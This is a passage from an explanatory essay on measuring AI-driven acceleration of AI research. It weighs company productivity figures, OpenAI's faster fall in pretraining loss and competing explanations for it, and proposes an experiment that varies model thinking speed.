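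Tadepalli's model leaves out experiments. Its fixed stock of computing is used only to run AI researchers, and he says the model can't show whether a shortage of computing for training or experiments would prevent an explosion. The 49% therefore applies to a case where AI researchers never wait for training runs. Adding that wait could lower the figure but not raise it. The model also doesn't distinguish between faster thinking and more copies, since both count as more research labour from the same chips.

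### What the companies measured in 2026

Observations from inside AI companies could in principle settle some of this, and several were published in 2026. In a securities filing that Infobae reported in October, Anthropic said each engineer was contributing over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. But writing code is only part of research. If it had taken up half of an engineer's time, doing it 45 times faster would make the whole job 1.96 times faster. METR's *Notes* summarise a similar argument by Thomas Kwa about an earlier Anthropic figure. He inferred from an eightfold increase in merged code that individual researchers had become more than twice as productive.

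Anthropic also estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, compared with less than 1% in February. Anthropic's own models produced the ratings behind this estimate. Tadepalli describes an Anthropic catalogue that divides the company's model research into 378 kinds of task, weights each by the staff time spent on it, and rates how far AI has automated it. Such an estimate measures who does the work, but not how long the work takes or how much of that time is spent waiting for experiments.

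The best evidence of faster results comes from OpenAI's figures for pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed 13 OpenAI models tested on the same sample of the company's code. The loss fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by 0.156 a year from February 2026, about seven times faster. A company can also lower its loss by using more computing power for training, so research itself did not necessarily become seven times faster.

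gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, offers an ordinary explanation that may be enough. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model it finished around March 2026 as the product of two years of research. On this account, once OpenAI had solved its problems, it could apply all the accumulated human ideas at once, using computing power that was already available. gw treats this as the default that other explanations must improve on, but doesn't claim to know that it is true.

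Loss also misses much of what makes a model useful. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive rewards for success. Lorica, in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), cites OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

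Anthropic's progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in late 2025, and many people credited AI coding agents. A comment on *nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests that Anthropic may instead have got the same benefit from reasoning training that OpenAI got a year earlier. OpenAI's progress sped up by a similar amount in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models and coding agents were still weak. Outsiders can't easily check which explanation is right. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on confidential evidence, but Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators found informative, and much of that was open to several interpretations.

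None of these figures isolates the effect of thinking speed, because models also became more capable, companies ran more copies of them, and the supply of chips kept growing. Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing devoted to running coding models grew 100-fold in six months. That growth could reflect faster agents, more agents, or longer reasoning by each. The timing is also inconclusive. OpenAI introduced the 750-token version of GPT-5.6 Sol in August 2026, six months after its loss began to fall faster, but it may have used fast hardware internally before then.

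An experiment could separate these causes. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and experimental computing, which they think would be cheaper with AI labour than with people. A company could vary speed in the same way. It could run one model on a set of real research problems at 54 and 750 tokens per second, allow each version the same computing for experiments, and compare how far they got in a month.
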